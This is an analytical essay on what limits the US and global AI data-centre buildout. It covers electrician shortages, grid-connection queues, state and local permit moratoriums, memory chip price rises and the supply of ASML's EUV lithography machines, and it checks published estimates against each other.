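Abilene suggests a higher number. Rosendin's workforce there peaked at about 1,800 people, and the first two phases have a capacity of 830 megawatts. In YazdanPanah's model, the average workforce is 42% of the peak. If the same was true of Rosendin over two years, it used about 1,500 person-years of labor, or 1,800 per gigawatt. Some of these workers were probably not electricians, which would lower the figure, but overtime would raise it. Rosendin also built 60% of the electrical infrastructure off site, which reduces the number of people needed on site. YazdanPanah's estimate for all trades is about 70% above CSIS's, so 1,800 person-years per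 gigawatt seems a reasonable upper figure for electricians.

The Bureau's projections imply that the United States has about 840,000 electricians. The table compares that number with SemiAnalysis's forecasts that the country will add 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030.

| Capacity added in a year | Electricians, at 900 per gigawatt | Electricians, at 1,800 per gigawatt | Share of all US electricians |
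|---|---|---|---|
| 21 gigawatts (2026) | 19,000 | 38,000 | 2–5% |
| 50 gigawatts | 45,000 | 90,000 | 5–11% |
| 84 gigawatts (2030) | 76,000 | 151,000 | 9–18% |

These figures assume that crews do all the work in the year a site opens. In a growing industry, crews are already working on next year's sites too, so the real numbers are higher. The table also leaves out power plants. If electricians do the same share of the work on a power plant as on a data center, a site with its own plant needs slightly more than twice as many electricians.

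In 2026 the buildout employs a small share of electricians, which helps explain why it has hired so quickly. Growth will be harder because the buildout would need another 57,000 to 113,000 electricians between 2026 and 2030, while the Bureau's projection implies that the whole trade will grow by about 30,000 in four years. AI builders would have to attract 14,000–28,000 more electricians each year, or 20–39% of projected annual openings, most of which are to replace electricians who leave.

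Pay would probably have to rise across the trade. Suppose a 1% raise for all electricians brings in 0.2% more labor and leads other employers to use 0.5% less. A raise of roughly 10–20% would then get AI builders the extra workers, about 70% of whom would come from other employers. The 0.2% and 0.5% figures are guesses. If both were half as large, the raise would have to be 20–40%.

Builders can afford high wages for electricians. Even if a gigawatt needs 1,800 electrician-years and every electrician earns three times the national median of $63,190, the wage bill is about $340 million. That is 0.8% of Epoch AI's $44 billion figure for a gigawatt, and less than the $375 million that a month's delay costs a compute rental company. Fortune (2026) cites an International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) estimate that electrical work makes up 45–70% of data center construction costs, but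 that presumably includes equipment and materials as well as wages.

### Who is counting the missing workers

Most headline shortage figures are far larger than those in the table, and most measure something else. The most common comes from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, which says the industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. These figures cover all American construction, and most of the 2026 demand comes from retirements.

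The association's model assumes 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion of construction spending. Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves $14 billion per gigawatt after computing hardware, which at that ratio would mean 48,000 jobs for a year. CSIS estimates 5,000. Data centers contain a lot of expensive machinery, so a ratio based on ordinary construction greatly overstates the labor they need.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, reports two other popular figures. In a paper that encourages investors to put money into such bottlenecks, Goldman Sachs's investment arm estimates that the United States will need 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030. JLL warns of 2.1 million unfilled jobs, but that figure covers skilled trades throughout the economy. Lightcast, which sells labor market data, has reported an annual shortfall of more than 1.7 million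 skilled workers, about twice the number of electricians in the country.

A few figures can't be right. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union, says that 7,000 electricians enter the trade each year and about 10,000 retire or change careers. If only 10,000 of the 840,000 electricians left each year, the average career would last 84 years.

In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) cited a commissioned analysis estimating that the company's building plans would require 20% of the existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians over five years. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites total just over 9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At 1,800 electrician-years per gigawatt, they would occupy about 0.4% of American electricians over five years. The 20% must refer to a narrow group of specialists, or to plans far larger than these sites.

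CSIS forecasts that the AI buildout will need between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, depending on how fast companies adopt AI. This range may be too low, because its highest scenario is based on about 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects 84 gigawatts of new data centers in 2030 alone.

Job advertisements are an even worse guide to how many workers are missing. Lichtenberg cites nearly 600,000 advertised jobs in the major trades last year, against about 150,000 people who entered through apprenticeships. But an electrician who leaves a local contractor for a data center fills one vacancy and creates another, so poaching can produce thousands of advertisements without changing the number of jobs or workers. The number of unfilled jobs also depends on pay, since a job that attracts nobody at $30 an hour may attract plenty of people at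 $42.

### Have worker shortages delayed data centers?

Much of the survey evidence suggests that competition for skilled workers makes data centers more expensive to build. In the Associated General Contractors of America survey, 58% of the firms that reported on data centers' effects said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49% reported pressure on wages, though neither figure shows that a data center opened late.

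In the same survey, 42% of firms reported that worker shortages had delayed projects, compared with 29% that blamed electrical equipment and 26% that blamed slow government approvals. But only 28% of firms had worked on a data center in the past year, so many of the delayed projects were probably ones that had lost workers to data centers. The share reporting labor delays was down from 45% the previous year, despite the boom in data center construction.

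Hansen says a lack of skilled workers caps how quickly builders can finish data centers in Georgia, the busiest state for data center construction at midyear. Only about six Georgia firms answered the survey, and a third of them, or about two, reported more competition for workers.

People who build data centers describe labor as a serious constraint. Ben Burgett of Gray Construction, which is overseeing a gigawatt of projects on seven campuses, told Bisnow that electricians are the "longest pole of a tent on every project". PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* argues that even projects with permits, financing and a grid connection are struggling to find workers. Finding workers or subcontractors was the most common challenge among the surveyed firms that build data centers. Tom's Hardware, however, ranks power as the biggest constraint and labor second.

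These accounts don't establish how many months of delay the shortage causes. Voltgrid News notes that CNBC's report from Texas did not link any project to a specific delay in months or megawatts. Labor delays are also hard to separate from other delays. If a transformer arrives three months late, the electricians who were going to install it may have left for another site, and the project then has to wait for electricians too.

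Labor can be the slowest step even in a very fast project. Rosendin's president said that at Abilene, equipment was on site before there were electricians available to install it. The site still began operating in just over a year.

Later sites will have to compete with each other for the same crews. Epoch AI projects that five Stargate sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, totaling 8.1 gigawatts, will all be finished in the last quarter of 2028. If they need as many electrical workers per megawatt as Rosendin had at its peak in Abilene, they will need about 17,600 at roughly the same time. People who start apprenticeships now won't have qualified by then, so contractors will have to rely mostly on overtime, traveling workers and hiring from other employers. If several of these sites slip into 2029 with their power and equipment already in place, that would be much stronger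 evidence of a labor limit than the surveys provide.

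## Permits, local consent and grid connections

Permits and grid connections have no lawful price that can rise until supply matches demand, so developers wait or go without. A contractor who is short of electricians can raise wages to attract more, but a developer who needs a zoning approval can't legally offer the planning board more money for it. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that US regulators decided grid operators should handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for a place in line.

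Money still helps, but only indirectly. A developer can buy a site that already has its approvals, pay for a substation, move to another county, sue, or lobby for different rules.

### From request to power

A grid connection starts with a request that states how much power a site will draw, where, and from when. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines or transformers that it would overload. They estimate the cost of the necessary upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer continues, a further study works out how to connect the site physically and what that will cost. Then the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades and turns on the power, sometimes in stages. xAI's data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts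 from the grid when it opened in 2024.

The studies are hard to speed up because they depend on each other. Suppose five projects need the same $100 million line and would pay $20 million each. If two drop out, the other three owe $33 million each. One of those may then leave as well, and the engineers have to start again with two. Works in Progress describes a 242-megawatt wind farm whose share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already running. At that rate, the upgrades for a gigawatt data center would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $44 billion it costs to build. Another year of studies would matter more to an AI company than that charge.

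For power plants, the median time from connection request to signed agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, and grid upgrades came after that. Data centers wait in a separate queue, for which the figures are rougher. CSIS estimated a wait of seven years in Northern Virginia, and Rabobank estimated three to seven years in general. The utility AEP Ohio expected to have no capacity for new data centers before the end of 2031.

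### The queue in Texas

In August, ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, had requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record demand. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) gives that figure and attributes about 90% of the requests to data centers. That is roughly 430 gigawatts, up from 143.5 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add 84 gigawatts of data centers in 2030, so most of the Texas requests can't be serious plans to build.

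Speculative requests are still rational. If a request costs $1 million and a confirmed connection adds $100 million to the value of the land, filing makes sense when the odds of getting the connection are better than one in a hundred. A company that wants a single data center may file in five places and see where it gets an answer first. Works in Progress reports that developers eventually withdrew 72% of all connection requests made since 2000. If the same share of the data center capacity requested in Texas were withdrawn, about 120 gigawatts would remain, still well above the state's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts. Nobody knows in advance which requests will be withdrawn, so engineers have to study many projects that will never be built. This lengthens the wait, and developers respond by filing earlier and more often.

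Most recent reforms try to make false requests more expensive or less disruptive. Grid operators have raised deposits, asked for proof that the developer controls the land, and required developers to disclose duplicate requests. According to the law firm Troutman, a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to make additional disclosures and accept power cuts. Operators are also studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes the results less. Sonal Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026) reports that power companies endorsed ERCOT's version of these group studies for large users in August 2026.

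Works in Progress goes further and proposes auctioning places in a fast-track group. Builders could then pay to shorten their wait, and we can guess how much they would pay. For a gigawatt site, power from on-site gas costs up to $530 million a year more than grid power. A builder who could use gas in the meantime would therefore pay at most about $2.1 billion, or 5% of the cost of the site, to be connected four years sooner. A builder who couldn't get an air permit for gas turbines would pay much more.

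AI builders would win most of these auctions. The auctions would usefully remove speculators, but they would also push other users back in the queue. The first phase of TSMC's chip factory in Arizona will draw 200 megawatts, so a data center that outbids others for a gigawatt takes capacity that could have supplied five factories of that size. I suspect regulators would find that harder to defend than a slow queue.

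### Buying approvals that already exist

Developers can buy sites that already have a grid connection, and some will pay to save time. QTS paid $55.1 million to bring a project forward by four months. Bitcoin miners are well placed to sell such sites because they built large connections before the AI boom. One miner, the Texas company Mara, now also develops sites for big cloud companies.

A sale like this doesn't add capacity to the grid. If the seller was a speculator who would never have built anything, the AI buildout gains capacity that would have sat unused. If the seller was mining bitcoin, AI takes over power that mining was using. If another AI builder wanted the site, total AI compute stays the same. Such sites are also limited, so each sale leaves fewer for the next buyer.

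Paying for grid upgrades adds capacity only where the utility's constraint is money. A developer can pay for a substation and perhaps for the transformers, but the payment doesn't give the utility permission to run a line across other people's land, and it doesn't move the project ahead of earlier requests. New York is considering a fund that data centers would have to pay into in advance. If every developer must pay, paying no longer gets a developer connected before its rivals, though it may still get more grid capacity built.

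### What is in force, and what is only proposed

New York has the first statewide pause on permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. It requires the state's environmental department to hold permit applications from data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless the department had already judged them complete, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Local governments can still issue their own permits, and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

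Lawyers differ in how they describe the length of New York's pause on large data center permits. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the state must finish an environmental impact statement within 12 months, but that the pause ends with the findings, not on a set date. A late study would therefore prolong the pause.

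New York's moratorium is a hard limit at one year for a large project with an incomplete application, because the developer can't pay to get the permit. On-site gas probably doesn't avoid the limit, since turbines need state air permits too. The national effect is small, though. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, which would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts of buildings and power equipment at Epoch AI's costs, excluding computing hardware. New York's connection queue held nearly 12 gigawatts, so either the $10 billion covers only the most advanced projects or much of the queue was never going to be built.

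Texas matters far more. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data center seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid before any of them could move forward. The audit covers up to 300 projects, some of which ERCOT had already planned to check (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT expected to finish by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). By November 18 the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), but those permits are separate from approval to connect to the grid.

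*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF estimated the Texas pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, less than a compute rental company loses per gigawatt from a single month's delay. BNEF's cost estimate makes sense if the delay is short, or if most of the 49.8 gigawatts wasn't close to opening.

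Local restrictions are spreading faster than state ones. On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). They passed 27 that restricted or expressed opposition to data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped projects. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers above 25 megawatts with about 80% of the vote. More than 25 New Jersey towns had bans by August (Hayes 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). In September, the board of Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia market, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD.

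These votes aren't a random sample of American opinion, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. Some of the votes are only advisory. Still, 40 out of 41 is a lopsided result, and local officials elsewhere will have noticed it.

Several of the most sweeping measures are not law:

- New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June, with some duties starting at 1 megawatt. It was still awaiting the governor's decision in early September, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.
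- Abbott called in June for a ban on data centers in rural Texas, as Goldenstein and Guo (2026), in *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas*, reported. The legislature doesn't meet until January 2027, and Abbott is leaving office.
- An Ohio constitutional amendment would ban data centers above 25 megawatts across the state. Its backers failed to collect the 413,000 valid signatures they needed for the 2026 ballot, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026), and now hope for 2027. Record turnout in November has made that harder, Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, found, because the number of signatures required depends on how many people voted.

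### Going to court

Litigation works best for developers who already hold a valid permit and have spent substantial money relying on it, because in many states they have a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. The property company Prologis is making this argument against Trenton. Prologis had a zoning certificate from December 2025 for a 250-megawatt data center and says it has spent more than $42 million. It sued on November 12, nine days after the vote, and the city says it will defend the case.

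Court challenges to moratoriums elsewhere have had mixed results. A North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt site, though for cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to another moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it was claiming, but the developer can file again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Cases in New Jersey and Michigan are at earlier stages.

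The threat of damages can be enough to end a moratorium. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to adopt one, repealed it in June after a developer sued for $100 million, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026). The county replaced it with a checklist of requirements. Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026), in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, nearly half of them outside any city, where county officials have little power to regulate development.

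A lawsuit can't create an approval that a developer never had, and it is slow. If Prologis waits six months for a ruling on a site of that size, it postpones about $225 million of revenue, at the $150 million per gigawatt-month estimated for developers. That is five times what the company says it has spent. Vested rights also give developers a reason to apply before a town changes its zoning rules, even if their projects aren't ready. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center in November under the old rules because the application had arrived before the new ones.

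### Going ahead without a permit

xAI took a more direct route in Memphis. It installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran some of them before it had permits. A compute rental company with that much capacity would lose about $160 million for each month it stood idle, so the temptation is obvious. The neighbors, meanwhile, had to live with emissions that no regulator had reviewed in advance.

xAI is still in court over the turbines, so there is no final ruling on what its head start will cost. The data center has been running in the meantime. If the eventual penalty is small compared with $160 million a month, other builders will draw the obvious conclusion, and a permit will look more like a fee than a limit. A court order to shut turbines down would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business. The same approach doesn't work for a grid connection, because the utility controls the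 switch.

### Lobbying for faster rules

Lobbying is the only one of these routes that can help every builder at once. A state could replace a first-come queue with an auction, pay for more engineers to run studies, or stop counties from banning data centers. These changes would cost the industry far less than a month of delay does, but they take at least a legislative session.

Data center companies gave thousands of dollars to the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, while Hood County was waiting for his office to rule on its moratorium (Love, 2026, *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*). This doesn't show that the money affected the ruling, but opponents can use the donations to suggest that it did.

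The industry's opponents lobby too. State lawmakers have filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. After November's election results, politicians have less reason to expect voters to reward them for speeding up projects. Some Texas operators have instead promised to meet Abbott's standards voluntarily, which may be the easiest way to get through an audit.

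### Can builders always go somewhere else?

So far, developers turned away in one place have mostly been able to build in another. But Texas, an obvious choice for developers turned away in Ohio, stopped approving grid connections in August. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction.

Regional closures to new data centers could start to limit the buildout suddenly. Suppose the country has 20 suitable regions, and each can take 5 gigawatts of new data centers a year. In 2026, when builders want to add about 21 gigawatts, 15 of the regions could close and the other five would still have enough room. In 2030, when builders want to add 84 gigawatts, closing four regions would leave room for only 80.

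The regions also affect each other. If 15 closed in 2026, the remaining five would each receive four times as many data centers as before, which would make ballot campaigns there more likely. Restrictions are therefore more likely to arrive together than if each region decided independently.

New rules mostly apply to new applications, so they will hardly affect the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis found in advanced construction for 2027. They could reduce the capacity that opens around 2029, because developers are looking for sites for those projects now. Over ten years, elections and court rulings can reverse bans or spread them.

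Counts of blocked projects don't measure how much capacity the country has lost. A developer who files in five places and builds in one may leave four cancellations on record without any loss of compute. New York's paused projects may resume, Trenton's project is in court, and the obstacle in Hill County is gone. Measuring the loss would require tracing where each company's customers and chips ended up. Without that, a long list of cancellations and a single famous project that moved successfully are both weak evidence about whether a national limit exists.

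### What it would take to win consent

Builders could afford to pay communities a lot. One percent of the cost of a gigawatt is $440 million, or $44,000 for each resident of a town of 10,000. New York's order required a state agency to draw up a framework to help towns negotiate for investment funds, infrastructure and local hiring. The unsigned bill would make large data centers pay for programs in the communities that host them.

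The evidence on whether such payments reduce opposition is mostly anecdotal. Andover Township, New Jersey, changed course to welcome a data center, then banned data centers after residents shouted at officials in a meeting that spread online. "All the money in the world isn’t worth the divisiveness," Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes. But he was one mayor speaking after the conflict had begun, and his view is little guide to what an early offer, paid directly to households, might have done. November's ballots are also weak evidence because they don't compare similar towns that received different offers.

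Local costs feed opposition. Residents in New Jersey complained about energy and water use, noise and pollution, and an activist in Trenton accused officials of secrecy. Abbott's audit covers the tax breaks developers receive and whether they bring their own power and water, which suggests voters want to know who is paying. Higher household electricity bills add to the resentment.

It is less clear that high premiums make things worse, since none of those complaints concerned what data centers pay for turbines or electricians. But a resident of Abilene who can't find an electrician knows that they have gone to work on data centers, and a town that hears of tripled pay may reasonably ask for more itself. A premium that gets one site built sooner could then make consent for the next one more expensive.

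## Memory chips and chipmaking machines

Unlike the price of a permit, the price of memory chips can rise until demand matches supply, and it roughly quadrupled between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Memory makers responded by moving factory capacity from chips for phones and personal computers to chips for AI. By contrast, only one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. It has raised prices cautiously, and it needs years to make many more machines.

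### How AI takes memory from phones

DRAM is the standard type of memory chip. An AI processor has to read through a model's billions of numbers repeatedly, and ordinary DRAM would leave it idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking DRAM chips beside the processor and connecting the stack to the processor with a very wide link. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that one of the latest HBM stacks moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM attached along the same length of the processor's edge would move 64–128 gigabytes a second, at most about a twentieth as much.

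High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses a lot of factory capacity because a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. An Nvidia H100 processor carries 80 gigabytes of HBM. The same wafer area could have produced 240–320 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 20 to 27 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate the market, and they compare what each product earns per wafer. If ordinary DRAM sells for $12 a gigabyte, Patel's rough figure for March, HBM has to sell for $36–48 to bring in as much from the same wafer, before the extra cost of stacking it. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a price range for the newest HBM in 2027 that works out to $24–44 a gigabyte. So ordinary memory can now earn more per wafer than HBM. In October 2025, the market research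 firm TrendForce already expected this to happen in 2026 (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025).

This hasn't helped phone makers much, because AI companies buy ordinary memory too. Cloud companies need it for the general-purpose servers that run alongside AI processors, and they have been ordering more of these servers to support AI agents.

### A fourfold price rise

TrendForce initially expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. It raised the forecast to 18–23% in October and to 45–50% by late November, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) puts later increases at about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third.

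Sales revenue is a useful check on these figures. DRAM makers took in $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up 29.4% from about $41.4 billion the quarter before, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 they took in $192.6 billion, about 4.7 times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If makers shipped 10–20% more memory over that year, the average price roughly quadrupled.

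The reported sixfold rise in memory chip prices by May 2026 can't be an average across all sales. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 3.7 times its level in the third quarter of 2025, so if the average price had risen sixfold, shipments would have fallen by more than a third. Prices could have risen sixfold for one type of chip, or for buyers without contracts. The 40% price increase for the third quarter of 2026 also looks too high as an average, since revenue rose by only 24.5%.

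Large AI buyers have some protection from rising memory prices. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported in July that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limit how fast the prices they pay can rise. Yicai reports that such caps now cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Phone and PC makers that buy on shorter contracts face price increases sooner.

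Even so, the memory premium is a significant cost for the AI industry. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, makes up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute costs, the break-even multiple is 15 for an input that makes up 5% of costs, but only about 2.5 for one that makes up 47%. At the same 47% share, the multiple is 1.9 for a compute rental company with a 30% margin.

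TrendForce expects memory's share of cloud companies' capital spending to reach 68% in 2027, which is hard to believe. It also expects that spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the amount spent on everything except memory would fall from 105 to 95. Cloud companies would be spending less on processors, buildings and power in a year when SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 50 gigawatts, up from 30.

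### What phone and computer makers lost

An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which used to cost around $50. By March it cost about $150, Patel estimated, and more expensive flash storage brought the total increase to roughly $150 per phone. Apple can absorb some of that, but makers of cheap phones can absorb less because memory is a larger share of their costs. For a hypothetical $150 phone with 4 gigabytes of DRAM, the same increase per gigabyte would add about $34, or 23% of the price, compared with 10% for DRAM in a $1,000 iPhone.

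Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, and said that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of cheap and mid-range models. These forecasts were steep, but TrendForce's October research points in the same direction. It found that phone production was still shrinking and memory makers were still moving capacity to servers (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

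If people bought half as many phones, that would free less than half of the memory phones use, because the loss would fall mostly on people who buy cheap phones, which have less memory. Suppose that 70 of every 100 phones have 4 gigabytes and 30 have 12. If buyers give up 45 of the cheap ones and 5 of the expensive ones, they free 240 of the 640 gigabytes, or 38%.

PC makers had trouble getting memory at any price in late 2025. One supplier stopped quoting prices and others hoarded stock, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). In 2026 suppliers have delivered the agreed amounts each quarter, but 蘇 reports that the supply of memory for PCs may shrink in 2027. Some brands are considering an older type of graphics memory to save money, but that may not work for long because memory makers are phasing it out.

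### When new memory factories open

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. According to Patel, they took three to six months to start building after prices rose, and a factory takes two years to complete. He therefore expected little output from new factories until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought a Taiwanese factory that had made older kinds of chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix fit more equipment into existing sites.

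TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) said in July that new factories at all three companies were coming online. This doesn't contradict Patel, since a factory usually fills with machines in stages after it opens. Prices should also respond gradually. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects quarterly price increases to shrink from 10–15% at the end of 2026 to 0–5% in the second half of 2027. On that forecast, memory would still cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

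Within a year, AI builders get most of their extra memory chips from supply that would otherwise go to other buyers. Within three years, they can get them from new factories, if those factories can get chipmaking machines.

### The machine that prints the circuits

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which sell for $300–400 million each, print the finest circuits on both processors and DRAM. The machines shoot lasers at tiny droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Mirrors direct the light onto a stencil of the circuit and then onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory etches the pattern, adds material, and repeats the process for the next layer. A wafer of advanced processors has about 70 printed layers, and about 20 of them need EUV. Each has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers.

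The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Its German partner Zeiss has worked on EUV since at least 1995. ASML had machines working in the early 2010s but didn't reach mass production until around 2020. A competitor would need the suppliers as well as the design. The newest generation of machines took 25 years of research, more than 2,000 Zeiss patents and about 1,200 partners, according to Zeiss. Patel thinks China will have working EUV machines by 2030, but not in large numbers.

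Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can produce, according to ASML's annual report, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. The machines need mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light, and even a tiny error in a mirror's shape or coating spoils the image. Zeiss spends months shaping the largest mirrors and checks them in a vacuum chamber weighing more than 150 tons. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) recounts that Zeiss's capacity also limited ASML's output in the previous decade, when EUV first became ready for mass production, and again during the pandemic chip boom. Zeiss says it can expand further this time if necessary.

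### How many gigawatts the machines allow

Patel estimated in March that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin hardware needs about 55,000 wafers of its most advanced processors. Each wafer has 20 EUV layers, and each exposure prints one layer across the whole wafer, so these processors need 1.1 million exposures. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. An EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time does about 590,000 exposures a year, so about 3.5 machines can do the exposures for one new gigawatt every year.

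Patel counted 250–300 EUV machines in chip factories and expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. ASML (2026) said in July that it would make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027. It was also looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110 and pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early.

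The table starts with 275 machines at the beginning of 2026, adds 65, 85 and 110 over the first three years, and then assumes 110 a year. It also assumes that every old machine keeps running and that a gigawatt always needs 3.5 machines.

| End of year | Machines installed | Gigawatts a year if AI gets a third | If AI gets half | If AI gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 32 | 49 | 97 |
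| 2028 | 535 | 51 | 76 | 153 |
| 2030 | 755 | 72 | 108 | 216 |

The 30 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2026 would occupy about a third of the EUV machines. The 90–100 gigawatts that Patel forecasts for 2029 would occupy more than half. The supply of EUV machines therefore allows the buildout to triple by the end of the decade, but only if AI takes chip capacity from phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The industry couldn't add 300 gigawatts in 2030 even if it outbid every other customer for that capacity.

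Some of these assumptions are too cautious. ASML's newer machines work faster, so the 30% increase in 2027 adds about 45% more capacity to expose wafers, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. But chipmakers are using EUV for more layers of each new generation of DRAM, so a gigawatt may need more exposures in 2030 than it does now.

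Chipmakers can't get an extra machine within a year by bidding more. ASML had already sold nearly all of its 2027 output by July. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October the company expected to fall short of demand in both years, and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Resale is unlikely to help either. Patel thinks anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them a $400 million machine should resell it for more than $1 billion, but he doubts ASML would sell to a speculator.

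### Why doesn't supply grow faster?

Dwarkesh Patel, who is not related to Dylan, finds this shortage hard to accept. When he interviewed Dylan on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, he estimated that the machines to make a gigawatt of chips every year cost $3–4 billion, or about $6 billion with the factory around them. He put the revenue from a gigawatt at $100 billion a year. Over five years the factory makes five gigawatts of chips. The first gigawatt earns revenue for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Dylan Patel objected that many other companies need a share of that revenue. Dwarkesh Patel halved it to allow for them and still had more than $100 for every dollar spent on the factory. He argued that with returns like that, somebody would surely find a way to make more mirrors.

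The $100 billion figure is much too high for today's labs, which average about $20 billion in revenue per gigawatt-year across all their compute. At that rate, 15 gigawatt-years would bring in $300 billion. The compute would cost about $195 billion, at $13 billion per gigawatt-year, leaving the lab $105 billion to pay for everything else, which is more than 17 times the cost of the factory. But if more compute pushed revenue per gigawatt down by a third, only about $5 billion would be left.

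Dylan Patel's first answer is that the mirrors take time to make. He said in March that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss probably do this work and that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so going from 65 machines a year to 110 would take about 800 more mirrors a year. Zeiss broke ground on a major expansion in May 2022, and in July 2026 ZEISS (2026) announced that staff were moving into the first building, which contains offices. Spending more today therefore can't change the number of mirrors available next year.

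But time explains less about the years after that. ASML plans to reach 110 machines without building new clean rooms, partly by cutting the build time per machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If it could have done this all along, something other than time was limiting production.

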